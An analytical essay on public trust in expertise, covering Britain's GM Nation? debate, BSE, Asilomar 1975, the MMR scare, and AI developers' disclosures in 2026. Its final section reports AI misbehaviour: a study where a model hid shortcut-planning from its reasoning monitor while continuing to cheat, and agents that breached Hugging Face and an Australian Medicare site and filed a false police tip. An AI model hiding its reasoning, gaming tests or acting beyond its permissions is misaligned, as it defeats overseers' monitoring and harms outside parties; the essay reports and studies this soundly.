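By 1999 supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products, and the industry had agreed to delay commercial planting until the trials ended. A government advisory commission proposed a national debate in the meantime, and ministers promised to consider public views before deciding. Gaskell (2004), in *Science policy and society*, quotes the official aim of informing the government about public opinion "particularly at the grass roots level".

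The debate, called GM Nation?, ran for six weeks in June and July 2003. Anyone could attend a meeting, read the booklet or fill in a feedback form. The journalist McCarthy reported 675 public meetings and more than 36,000 written responses, although the Open University says estimates of the number of meetings range from 400 to 700. Coghlan reported in *UK public strongly rejects GM foods* that at least 8,000 people attended and that there were 1,200 letters.

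Most respondents were hostile to GM crops and food. Just over half never wanted GM crops grown, 86% were unhappy about the idea of eating GM food, and 85% thought GM crops would mainly benefit producers. According to *GM debate reveals widespread public distrust*, Friends of the Earth, which campaigned against GM crops, stressed that only 2% found the crops acceptable "in any circumstances" and only 8% were happy to eat the food.

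People chose whether to take part, so these percentages describe only the participants. To see how far the wider public agreed, the debate's evaluators commissioned a survey from the polling company MORI, which interviewed a representative sample of 1,363 people at home between July and September 2003. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) puts overall opposition to GM food in that survey at 36%. The forms and the survey asked different questions, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

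The survey also found widespread doubts about GM food. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 85% thought too little was known about long-term health effects, and 79% wanted organisations separate from government to regulate GM food. Yet 45% agreed that GM crops could benefit consumers, and 56% that they could benefit people in developing countries. Many people evidently had doubts and also saw possible benefits, which a single figure for or against GM food conceals.

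The organisers expected self-selection, so they also set up ten discussion groups, with 77 members in all, and excluded anyone who already knew much about GM crops or was involved in the controversy. Each group met at the beginning and end of the consultation, and in between the members looked into the subject for themselves. They became more willing to accept some benefits, such as medical uses, but more worried about every risk the organisers asked about. The board running the debate concluded that people's attitudes hardened as they engaged with the issue.

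Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003) overstates the study's result in its title. The groups answered questions about their attitudes, but nobody tested their knowledge before or afterwards. They chose their own reading during a national argument, and there was no comparison group that had read nothing. The result counts against the simplest deficit model, but a study of 77 people cannot establish that understanding creates opposition.

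The strongest complaints were about how the government had organised the debate. A committee of MPs called it "an opportunity missed" in *Conduct of the GM public debate*. The official economic and scientific reviews and the field trial results came out too late to inform the discussion, and the debate reached few people who did not already have an opinion. The independent evaluators, Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, had access behind the scenes and judged the process innovative but seriously flawed. One evaluator told FoodNavigator that such a debate needs careful design, more time and probably a little more money.

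Many participants doubted that the debate could affect anything and suspected that ministers had already decided. The board's report, quoted in FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003), described a belief that the debate was "only a camouflage". In March 2004 the government refused to allow commercial growing of the GM beet and oilseed rape from the trials, and approved the maize with conditions. Bayer, which owned the maize, then abandoned it as uneconomic. No farmer in Britain has grown a GM crop commercially since.

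Opponents got most of what they wanted, but it is unclear whether the debate was the reason. The government's decision on each crop matched the wildlife results, and it might have decided the same way without the public meetings. Participants could not tell whether their questions had changed anything.

### Why the United States reacted differently

The American approval process for GM food was at least as specialised as the British one, and in some ways lighter. From 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treated most GM foods like any other food, and companies consulted it voluntarily. Farmers first planted GM soya commercially in 1996, and by 2000 it covered more than half of American soya fields, with little public resistance. If closed expertise were enough to cause distrust, we would expect Americans to have objected as strongly as the British did.

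BSE is the most popular explanation for the difference. Britain had the worst epidemic in the world, while the United States found its first case only in December 2003. PABE participants did bring up BSE, but as a typical example of how institutions behave. But Austria recorded no case of BSE until 2001, four years after more than 1.2 million Austrians, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against GM food and crops. The timing in Britain doesn't fit well either. The tomato purée sold well just after the announcement of March 1996, and in the European Commission's Eurobarometer surveys British support for GM food was considerably higher late that year than in 1999. BSE may have made people readier to distrust official assurances, but something else turned them against GM food.

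Unlabelled soya is a plausible explanation for why GM food met more opposition in Britain than in the United States. British campaigners could tell shoppers that companies had put GM ingredients into their food without asking them. American shoppers had no labels either, but most of them never noticed. In a 2003 poll by the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology, more than half of Americans believed they had never eaten GM food, although it was widespread in supermarkets. Many participants in FDA focus groups in 2000 were astonished to learn how common it was. They were less worried about their health than angry that they hadn't been told, and Europeans had made much the same complaint.

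The early calm in the United States was therefore partly due to ignorance, and is poor evidence that people trusted the experts. It also did not last. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 57% of American adults said GM foods were generally unsafe to eat and 37% said they were safe, though Americans had been eating them for nearly two decades and were still buying them.

Retailers probably made the biggest practical difference. A few chains sold most of Britain's groceries, many of them under their own names, and they competed on reputation. Iceland, a frozen-food chain, removed GM ingredients from its own products in 1998, and its larger rivals followed after a burst of hostile newspaper coverage in February 1999. No major American chain did the same. Once British shops had removed GM food, there were no sales to indicate whether shoppers would have accepted it, so opponents and supporters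 could each claim to speak for them.

Campaign groups helped bring this about, and they were better placed than their American counterparts. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth had allies in the tabloid press and organic farming, as well as the Prince of Wales, who publicly criticised GM crops in 1998. But campaigners were also active in the United States, so campaigning alone cannot explain why only the British public responded.

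Gaskell and colleagues compared European and American surveys in *Science* in 1999 and found that Americans trusted their food regulators more. This fits Wynne's view that people judge an institution by its record, since the FDA had no recent failure comparable to BSE. But the comparison does not show whether Americans accepted GM food because they trusted the FDA, or kept trusting the FDA because nobody had drawn their attention to what it had allowed.

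The two countries differed in all these ways at once, so comparing them cannot show how much each cause mattered. Most likely, the soya shipments gave campaigners a grievance, distrust of official assurances made people receptive to it, and competition between supermarkets turned it into a commercial ban. Expert knowledge was closed to the public in both countries, but this became a scandal only where people found out that a decision had been made without them.

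### Did trust collapse in 1996?

Wynne rejects the usual story that the British public trusted science until the BSE announcement in 1996, calling it a "creation myth". He says there were plenty of examples of open mistrust well before then, and even more of ambivalence that nobody voiced. People depended on experts and behaved as if they trusted them because they had no choice. He doubts that attitudes ever changed suddenly. In his account, the change was that governments and companies asked people to take more and more on faith in the name of science.

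Wynne offers no series of polls in support, but some exist. The British Social Attitudes survey asked people whether they trusted governments to put the nation's needs above their party's interests at least most of the time. The share who did was 33% in 1991, 24% in 1994 and 22% in 1996, so most of the decline came before Dorrell's statement. MORI asked which kinds of people the public generally trusted to tell the truth. The share who trusted government ministers was 16% in 1983, 11% in 1993 and 12% in 1997, the year after the announcement, so trust in ministers was already very low before it.

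In the same MORI series, 63% of people trusted scientists in 1997 and 65% in 2003. People still trusted scientists in general through the GM controversy, which agrees with Wynne's claim that the public never rejected science as such. But MORI did not ask about scientists before 1997, so the series cannot show whether trust in them fell in 1996.

The polls therefore contradict a general collapse in trust, but they do not refute Phillips's narrower claim that people had stopped believing government statements about risk. A question about whether ministers tell the truth is too broad to detect that change. Someone could have had a low opinion of ministers for years and still have believed them about beef, perhaps because she assumed they were repeating what scientists had told them. The scandal would have ended that belief without changing her answer to MORI.

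### Gene-edited crops in 2026

Similar arguments have returned over gene editing, which alters an organism's own DNA at a chosen place, often without adding genes from another species. England relaxed its rules with the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023, which created a separate category for plants and animals with changes that traditional breeding could also have produced. The system took effect for plants on 13 November 2025. Developers must notify the government and get permission to sell the food, and officials keep a public register, but shops do not have to label the food. Scotland and Wales still apply the older GM rules, and Northern Ireland follows EU law.

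A 2018 EU court ruling placed gene-edited crops under GM law. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to exempt plants whose edits could have arisen in conventional breeding. Breeders would have to label the seed but not the food made from it, and crops edited to tolerate weedkiller would remain under the stricter rules. The new rules apply only two years after the regulation takes effect, so the older GM law still governed gene-edited crops in 2026. In May 2025 the British government had agreed to negotiate a food-trade deal that would bind Britain to many EU food rules, which left English breeders unsure how long their separate system would last.

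## Cases that complicate the pattern: recombinant DNA and the MMR vaccine

In the disputes over Cumbrian lamb and British beef, officials kept their doubts to themselves and the public stopped believing them. Two other disputes make it harder to claim that distrust arises whenever, or only when, specialists hold knowledge that outsiders cannot check. In 1974 American biologists publicised the possible dangers of their own work, then decided largely among themselves how to control it. After 1998 many British parents turned against the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, although most of the evidence about its safety was in published journals.

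### Biologists halt their own experiments

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genes from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment after asking other colleagues.

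By 1973 a new enzyme had made it much easier to cut and join DNA. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how biologists at a conference that June voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences and to publish their letter. (Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health, or NIH, the main American funder of medical research, during the later dispute.) The Academy turned to Berg, whose committee held a press conference in July 1974 and asked scientists worldwide to voluntarily stop two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. No accident had happened and no law required the announcement, so this was candour in the full sense.

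### Who decided at Asilomar

The committee had also proposed an international meeting, which took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. Other accounts put the number of journalists at 16. Attendance was by invitation, and Berg made the final decisions about the list. The journalists could listen to everything but had to agree not to file a story until the conference ended.

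Four lawyers also attended. One of them, Dworkin, recalls in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (1978) that the chair ignored questions about public policy or ruled them out of order until Wednesday evening, when three of the lawyers got 20 minutes each. The scientists reacted most strongly to Dworkin's talk, in which he told them that anyone injured by their work might sue them.

Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the research on their own. The group wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. Conference participants never formally discussed the letter, and none of the group's members came. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, quotes one member who thought that a lone left-winger among 150 people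 would have been "a set-up".

The organisers also kept large subjects off the agenda. In his opening remarks, David Baltimore, a biologist on the committee, said the technology was possibly the most potent one for biological warfare, but that the meeting was not designed to deal with that. One working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against military uses. Baltimore said the committee had left this out because participants were split, with some seeing it as a matter of free inquiry. Cobb notes that the Soviet Union had already begun a weapons programme using recombinant DNA.

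Asilomar also left out the genetic alteration of human beings. The historian Charles Weiner, whom the anti-GM campaign site GMWatch (2025) quotes, said that the conference dealt with "the means, not the ends". Many outsiders had been worried about the ends. When Berg presented his plans at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, he wanted to discuss health hazards, but European students argued until midnight about the ethics of engineering people. After Asilomar, according to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the German and American debates, the American argument moved from altering human nature to escaped microbes, regulation and the public's role. Wynne's complaint that institutions choose the question before they consult anyone applies here, even though these scientists were unusually frank about the question they had chosen.

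### The safety rules

The organisers spent the last night writing a statement, which the participants received in the morning and had to approve by noon. The Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg complained that the organisers were railroading the group. Only four or five people voted against the statement.

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* let most research resume, on condition that the precautions matched the estimated risk. At the lowest of its four levels, staff wore laboratory coats and did not eat, drink or smoke at work. The next level banned sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth, which was then common. Moderate-risk work required gloves and air pressure low enough to draw air into the room, and high-risk work required air locks, showers and filtered or incinerated exhaust. From the moderate level up, researchers also had to use bacteria and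 DNA carriers that could barely multiply outside a laboratory, so that an escaped organism would probably die. The statement put off some experiments, including any with genes for toxins or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

The text is open about how little was known, calling the first risk estimates "difficult and intuitive" and stating that they are expected to be revised. But according to Fredrickson, the Academy's president remarked that the organisers had written it only for people who already knew the field. An NIH committee adopted the provisional version as interim rules the day after the conference ended, and the NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976.

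### Cambridge appoints a citizen board

That summer the dispute reached Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a special laboratory for the research. The city council held two hearings before overflowing audiences. At the second, on 7 July, it voted 5–4 to ask for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed the two strictest levels of containment, P3 and P4, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. It also voted to create an Experimentation Review Board.

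The city manager, James Sullivan, explained his choice of board members in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He approached residents from different walks of life, including a nurse, a structural engineer, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a businessman and former mayor, and an infectious disease doctor. He rejected a panel of scientists because the dispute was between scientists, and he doubted that he could find knowledgeable ones without a settled view. He also rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral members because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral ones. The board could hire consultants and ask Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for safety reports and laboratory plans.

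The members spent about four months reading, visiting laboratories and hearing scientists on both sides. They also held a mock trial in which the two camps questioned each other. In January 1977 they recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with extra conditions. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made these recommendations law. It required a specially weakened strain of bacteria for all P3 work, a community member on each university's safety committee, and review of every project by a new city committee. It also banned P4 experiments and set a fine of $200 a day for violations.

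Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that the biologist George Wald, who opposed the research, and the biochemist Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both praised the board's "sober judgement", although Meselson thought the P3 rules strict enough for P4 work. The council passed the ordinance 9–0. According to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*, Mayor Alfred Vellucci voted for it only after his proposal for a complete ban had failed, and he filed an affidavit recording his opposition.

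A few residents with no stake in the research learned enough about a disputed science to write rules that specialists respected, and, unlike the participants in GM Nation?, they saw their conclusions become law. Nobody surveyed other people in Cambridge before and after, so we don't know whether they came to trust the universities more. Sullivan also picked the members himself, so the result depended partly on his judgement of character. Wald and Vellucci still opposed the research after the board's work, but the city had a procedure for deciding.

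### A model, or a way of keeping control?

Admirers of Asilomar remember scientists who stopped their own work, warned the public and built a safety system that laboratories still use. Dworkin defended the organisers' motives, pointing out that they invited the press and their opponents and risked their colleagues' anger. But he found the procedure almost unbelievable for a body making public policy, with about 35 scientists for every policy expert, and judged it an unsatisfactory model.

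The historian and bioethicist Hurlbut (2025) goes further in *Taking responsibility*, arguing that the lasting legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves and so earn public trust. In the essay's opening, republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, he argues that this approach may win acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a while, but has ultimately produced "reactive distrust".

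The years after 1975 fit Hurlbut's argument in part. Fredrickson describes half a decade of recriminations, with hearings, lawsuits and bills in Congress. But the quarrel then faded while specialists stayed largely in charge, and in 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by recombinant bacteria with very little public opposition. GM soya came from the same science, so closed expertise alone cannot explain why people accepted the insulin and many Europeans refused the soya. Diabetics got an obvious benefit from the insulin and knew what they were injecting, whereas British shoppers saw no such benefit from the soya and did not know when they were eating it. Hurlbut could reply that the resentment appeared later, over food, but a theory that allows distrust to surface anywhere after any delay is hard to test.

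Some scientists drew the opposite lesson, that they had brought the trouble on themselves by speaking up. Their announcement did give people something to argue about, but no one knows how the public would have reacted to learning of the experiments from a leak or an infected technician.

In February 2025 about 300 people from 25 countries met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference, this time with artists, social scientists and indigenous organisations among them. They issued no joint statement. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes 27 separate "entreaties", each of which needed the support of only 10% of attendees. One condemns biological weapons, the subject Baltimore had ruled out in 1975. Another, on AI models that help design biological molecules, suggests "data access levels"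 that would restrict a model according to its risk, as biosafety levels do for microbes. It also suggests screening that could catch harmful designs nobody has seen before. One discussion group considered Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences. Its developers had left viruses that infect people out of the training data, but within a month of publication a user had added them back and shared the result. The NIH could enforce restraint in 1975 because it paid for most of the American work, but it had no comparable power over someone with a downloaded model.

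*Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026), an essay on the blog Making Science Public, welcomes the open disagreement at the 2025 meeting but argues that the meeting produced weaker commitments than the one in 1975. The scientists of 1975 promised to limit their own work, and the NIH could turn that promise into rules. The 2025 entreaties ask other people to act and don't bind those who sign them. An attendee writing for GMWatch complained that no one at the 2025 meeting asked why trust in biotechnology had broken, which is a fair question, though GMWatch is a campaign group with its own answer.

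### The MMR scare

On 28 February 1998 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published a paper by the London gastroenterologist Andrew Wakefield and 12 colleagues. It described 12 children with bowel disease and developmental disorders, mostly autism. In eight cases the parents or a doctor linked the start of the symptoms to the MMR vaccine. Wakefield and his colleagues had no comparison group and wrote that they had not proved an association. At a press conference Wakefield went beyond the paper and recommended separate vaccines for measles, mumps and rubella.

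Such cases would turn up even if the vaccine were harmless. British children had the MMR jab soon after their first birthday, and parents often notice the first signs of autism in the following year. If 600,000 children have the jab in a year, 1 in 500 is autistic, and the first signs appear evenly over the next 12 months, about 23 children would show them within a week of the injection by coincidence alone. Only a comparison with unvaccinated children can show whether the vaccine adds to that number. In 2002, Madsen and colleagues compared the records of about 537,000 Danish children and found that autism was no more common among the vaccinated.

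In 1997, before Wakefield's paper, the *South Wales Evening Post* ran a campaign about parents who blamed MMR for their children's problems. Mason and Donnelly (2000) found that uptake then fell by 13.6% in the newspaper's distribution area and by 2.4% in the rest of Wales. This comparison is better evidence of the campaign's effect than a national trend would be, because the two areas shared a health service and official advice.

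National coverage peaked in 2002, when reporters typically set Wakefield or a worried parent against a health official, as if the evidence were evenly divided. *Towards a better map* (2003), by Hargreaves, Lewis and Speers of Cardiff University, reported a public survey from that year in which 53% thought there was equal evidence on both sides and only 23% knew that most of it favoured the vaccine. The survey cannot prove that the coverage caused the mistake, though it is hard to think of another likely source.

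In England about 91% of children had received MMR by their second birthday in 1997–98. The figure fell to about 80% in 2003–04 and rose above 92% in 2012–13. Doctors in England and Wales confirmed 56 cases of measles in 1998 and more than 1,300 in 2008. In 2012 and 2013 an outbreak centred on Swansea, in the *Evening Post*'s area, led to more than 1,000 reported cases, many of them in teenagers who had missed the vaccine as infants.

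In February 2004 the journalist Brian Deer revealed in the *Sunday Times* that Wakefield had received money for research from lawyers preparing a case against the vaccine's manufacturers. Ten of his co-authors soon withdrew the suggestion of a link. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, found him guilty of dishonesty in January 2010, *The Lancet* retracted the paper days later, and he lost his licence that May. In 2011 the *British Medical Journal* called the work fraudulent. The retraction came too late to explain most of the recovery. Uptake was already back to about 88% among children who turned two in the year to March 2010, nearly all of whom had been due the jab before *The Lancet* acted. (Since the peak of 2012–13 it has slipped again, to about 89%, for reasons that seem to include difficulty in getting appointments.)

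### Did officials cause the distrust?

Officials gave parents some grounds for suspicion. In 1992 the health department stopped using two brands of MMR because their mumps component, which Canada had already dropped, occasionally caused a mild meningitis. General practitioners earned extra money for reaching vaccination targets, which made their advice look less impartial. The National Health Service refused to offer single vaccines, arguing that children would go unprotected between injections. This was sensible medicine, but to hesitant parents it looked like a refusal to take them seriously. In December 2001 the prime minister, Tony Blair, citing privacy, declined to say whether his baby son had had MMR. Ministers were also asking parents to trust them only a few years after their assurances that beef was safe had proved wrong.

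None of this concealed a link with autism, because no link existed. It was Wakefield who hid something important, and the parents who relied on him misplaced their trust. The American experience is also evidence against official secrecy as the main cause. According to Smith and colleagues (2008), the share of American children who missed MMR but had their other vaccines peaked at about 2%, and it had fallen again before the national media took up the story. However, American schools require vaccination, so journalism alone cannot explain the difference from Britain.

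If closed expertise means official secrecy, the MMR case is strong evidence that it was not necessary for the scare. If the term includes specialisation, the expertise was closed, because parents could not check the epidemiology themselves. But they could not check it in 1996 either, when more than nine in ten had their children vaccinated, so their inability to check it cannot explain the sudden fall in uptake. Uptake is also an imperfect measure of trust. Some parents who refused MMR paid private clinics for single vaccines, so they still trusted vaccination but not the official schedule, while others probably went along with MMR despite serious doubts.

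### What a few famous cases can establish

Historians chose most of these disputes because trust broke down in them. The political scientist Barbara Geddes showed in 1990 how badly choosing cases by their outcome can mislead. Some scholars had argued that repressing trade unions helped poor countries grow, because several of the fastest-growing countries had done it. When she looked at developing countries in general, the relationship largely disappeared, because many slow-growing countries had repressed their unions too.

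Studying only disputes can be misleading here too. Suppose 100 technologies all depend on knowledge outsiders cannot check, and 5 of them provoke a public revolt. A historian who studies only those 5 will find closed expertise every time and may conclude that it causes revolts, even though the other 95 had it too and provoked none. Testing whether closed expertise is enough to cause a revolt also requires studying the quiet cases, such as insulin.

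In principle, one clear case of distrust without closed expertise would show that closed expertise is not necessary for distrust, and the MMR scare comes close. But a handful of cases cannot show how often secrecy leads to distrust or how much candour lowers the odds. Even the comparisons with a built-in control, such as the one in south Wales, each cover a single place and a single scare.

Hindsight is also a problem, and studying more cases would not remove it, because whoever sorts the cases usually knows how they ended. Officials' hesitation over BSE in 1988 now looks like concealment. If the disease had turned out to be harmless to people, the same hesitation would probably look like ordinary caution.

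## What AI developers disclose and what they withhold

Nobody knows yet how the arguments over AI will end, so readers can judge developers' conduct without hindsight. By late 2026 the leading AI developers were publishing more about the dangers of their products than British ministers ever did about the dangers of beef, but they were also withholding much of the most important evidence.

### What developers publish

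A company that releases a new model usually publishes a model report, or system card, with test results for useful abilities and for dangerous ones such as planning a cyberattack. Most leading developers also have a public safety policy that defines levels of danger and promises stricter precautions once a model reaches them. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its upcoming Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities in that field at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

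Companies also publish accounts of their own failures. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that by mid-October OpenAI had described 19 cases in which its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) misbehaved. In July its models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner.

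Developers sometimes publish research that exposes weaknesses in their own methods. Advanced models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch cheating, such as a shortcut that passes a test without doing the task. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by OpenAI researchers, reports that a model penalised for planning shortcuts in this reasoning learned to hide the plans and went on taking shortcuts. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had become more honest. Publishing the result was candid, though few people outside the field will come across it.

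### What they keep back

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, gives companies up to 100 points, one for each item of information they disclose. In the 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 41 points. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, how the public uses their models, and what effects that use has.

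The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the researchers had since changed many questions and added companies such as xAI, so the fall does not prove that each company became more secretive. The index also counts disclosures without testing whether they are true or usable. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose almost everything the index covers, although IBM has less to lose by doing so because it is not competing to build the most capable model.

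Companies may have legal as well as commercial reasons to keep quiet about training data. In a lawsuit by authors, the court found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, and in 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. The public learned the scale of the downloading from the court case rather than from a model report.

Outsiders know least about models that a company uses but has not released. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which gives the company's view of how dangerous its models are, covered one such model, called Model 2. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. He could think of good reasons not to release it, but he noted that the report covered events only up to 15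 July, and that a month's delay now matters much more than it did a year ago.

### A risk report in two versions

METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has compared some of what Anthropic publishes with what it keeps private. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but not the argument. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that included too few people and offered too coarse a set of answers, and it had counted one missing response as negative. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed on the published evidence alone, but that later evidence, including its own tests, persuaded it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the public report only summarised the survey, so ordinary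 readers had little chance of finding the error.

The August report differed in a more important way from the private version that METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, compares the two. In the published version, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

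The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best guess but left out the uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days after the review came out, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

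METR also published its own estimate of the acceleration on the same day as that review. From 12 August to 29 October, it had studied internal training data and test scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research.

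METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR controlled its own conclusions and had secured the right to say when a redaction mattered. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

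Readers know METR's verdict, how unsure METR is of it, and roughly what was redacted. They cannot tell whether another evaluator would have reached the same verdict, which matters because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive.

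### Weaknesses in cryptography

Anthropic handled two sets of discoveries about cryptography in opposite ways within five months. It disclosed one set in detail in July 2026, when it published attacks that its model Mythos Preview had found on HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital messages, and on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The HAWK attack cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic released full papers, the HAWK code and a record of the model's reasoning on AES. It had told HAWK's designers about the attack in June.

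Publishing the attacks endangered nobody, because no one was using HAWK yet and the AES attack did not work on the full cipher. It also let outsiders check the results. Anyone can run a complete attack like the one on HAWK and see whether it recovers the key, but checking a theoretical speed-up like the AES result often takes experts, according to the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026). Anthropic's own researchers needed nearly a month to be confident of an AES attack that the model had found in a week. In its post, the company also asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness in something people were already using.

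On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had "promptly" reported these to the American government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, but that they would move their own systems to newer standards by mid-2027 instead of several years later.

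The announcement followed a week of rumours. On 2 December, the National Security Agency had urged a faster move to the newer standards without identifying the weak ones. Anthropic had also published unrelated papers on the mathematics behind those newer standards, so people had two stories to follow at once. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Withholding details did not keep the public calm, though a fuller account might have helped attackers.

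The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the American government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and saw no immediate threat. But outsiders cannot check whether the companies told the government promptly, because the companies withheld the dates, which might reveal something about how fast the models work. To avoid this problem, security researchers publish a digital fingerprint of a sealed document, which lets them prove later that the document existed on that day without revealing its contents. The joint statement includes no such fingerprint.

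### Incidents reported late

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that holds statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using emails and text messages that a minister later presented to parliament.

The agent got in early on 19 June, Australian time, after failing to get private data from another agency. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. Its email of 10 September explained how the model had made the server carry out its instructions, listed what it had read, reported no sign of access to patient records, and offered a briefing. But OpenAI sent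 the email to an address for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later.

The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email, and Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September. He criticised both the delay and the use of a general mailbox (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). His own government was not quick either, and its staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

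Anthropic had a smaller incident of the same kind in July, when its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam. The company described the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other unintended actions on real websites. It called their impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

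OpenAI seems not to have known about the breach for most of the 83 days before its email, so treating these delays simply as concealment would be a mistake. The usual picture of closed expertise, in which insiders know what outsiders don't, fits only the last 29 days. Before that, the company had the records but had not looked at them. An outsider who trusted OpenAI to disclose a breach would have been relying on it to detect the breach as well as to report it honestly.

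### When is secrecy justified?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the developers' case for withholding some information about safety. Some of it could help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Anthropic therefore gives outside evaluators deep access and lets them publish their reasoned conclusions. METR's team now has access similar to an employee's.

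The misuse argument for secrecy is strongest for the December cryptography findings, because publishing a method could give attackers a tool before anyone had time to replace the weak systems. That argument should weaken as those systems are replaced. A company can keep a trade secret indefinitely, however, and the secrecy mostly benefits the company.

The claim that disclosure would speed up rivals is harder to assess. A company might keep its methods from competitors because it believes AI is advancing dangerously fast or because it wants to stay ahead, and the redactions would look the same either way. One way to tell the motives apart is to ask whether the company would show the material to people who don't compete with it, or publish it once it is too old to help a rival. A company concerned only with safety should have little objection to either. Anthropic has gone some way towards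 the first by giving METR access, although it could refuse individual requests.

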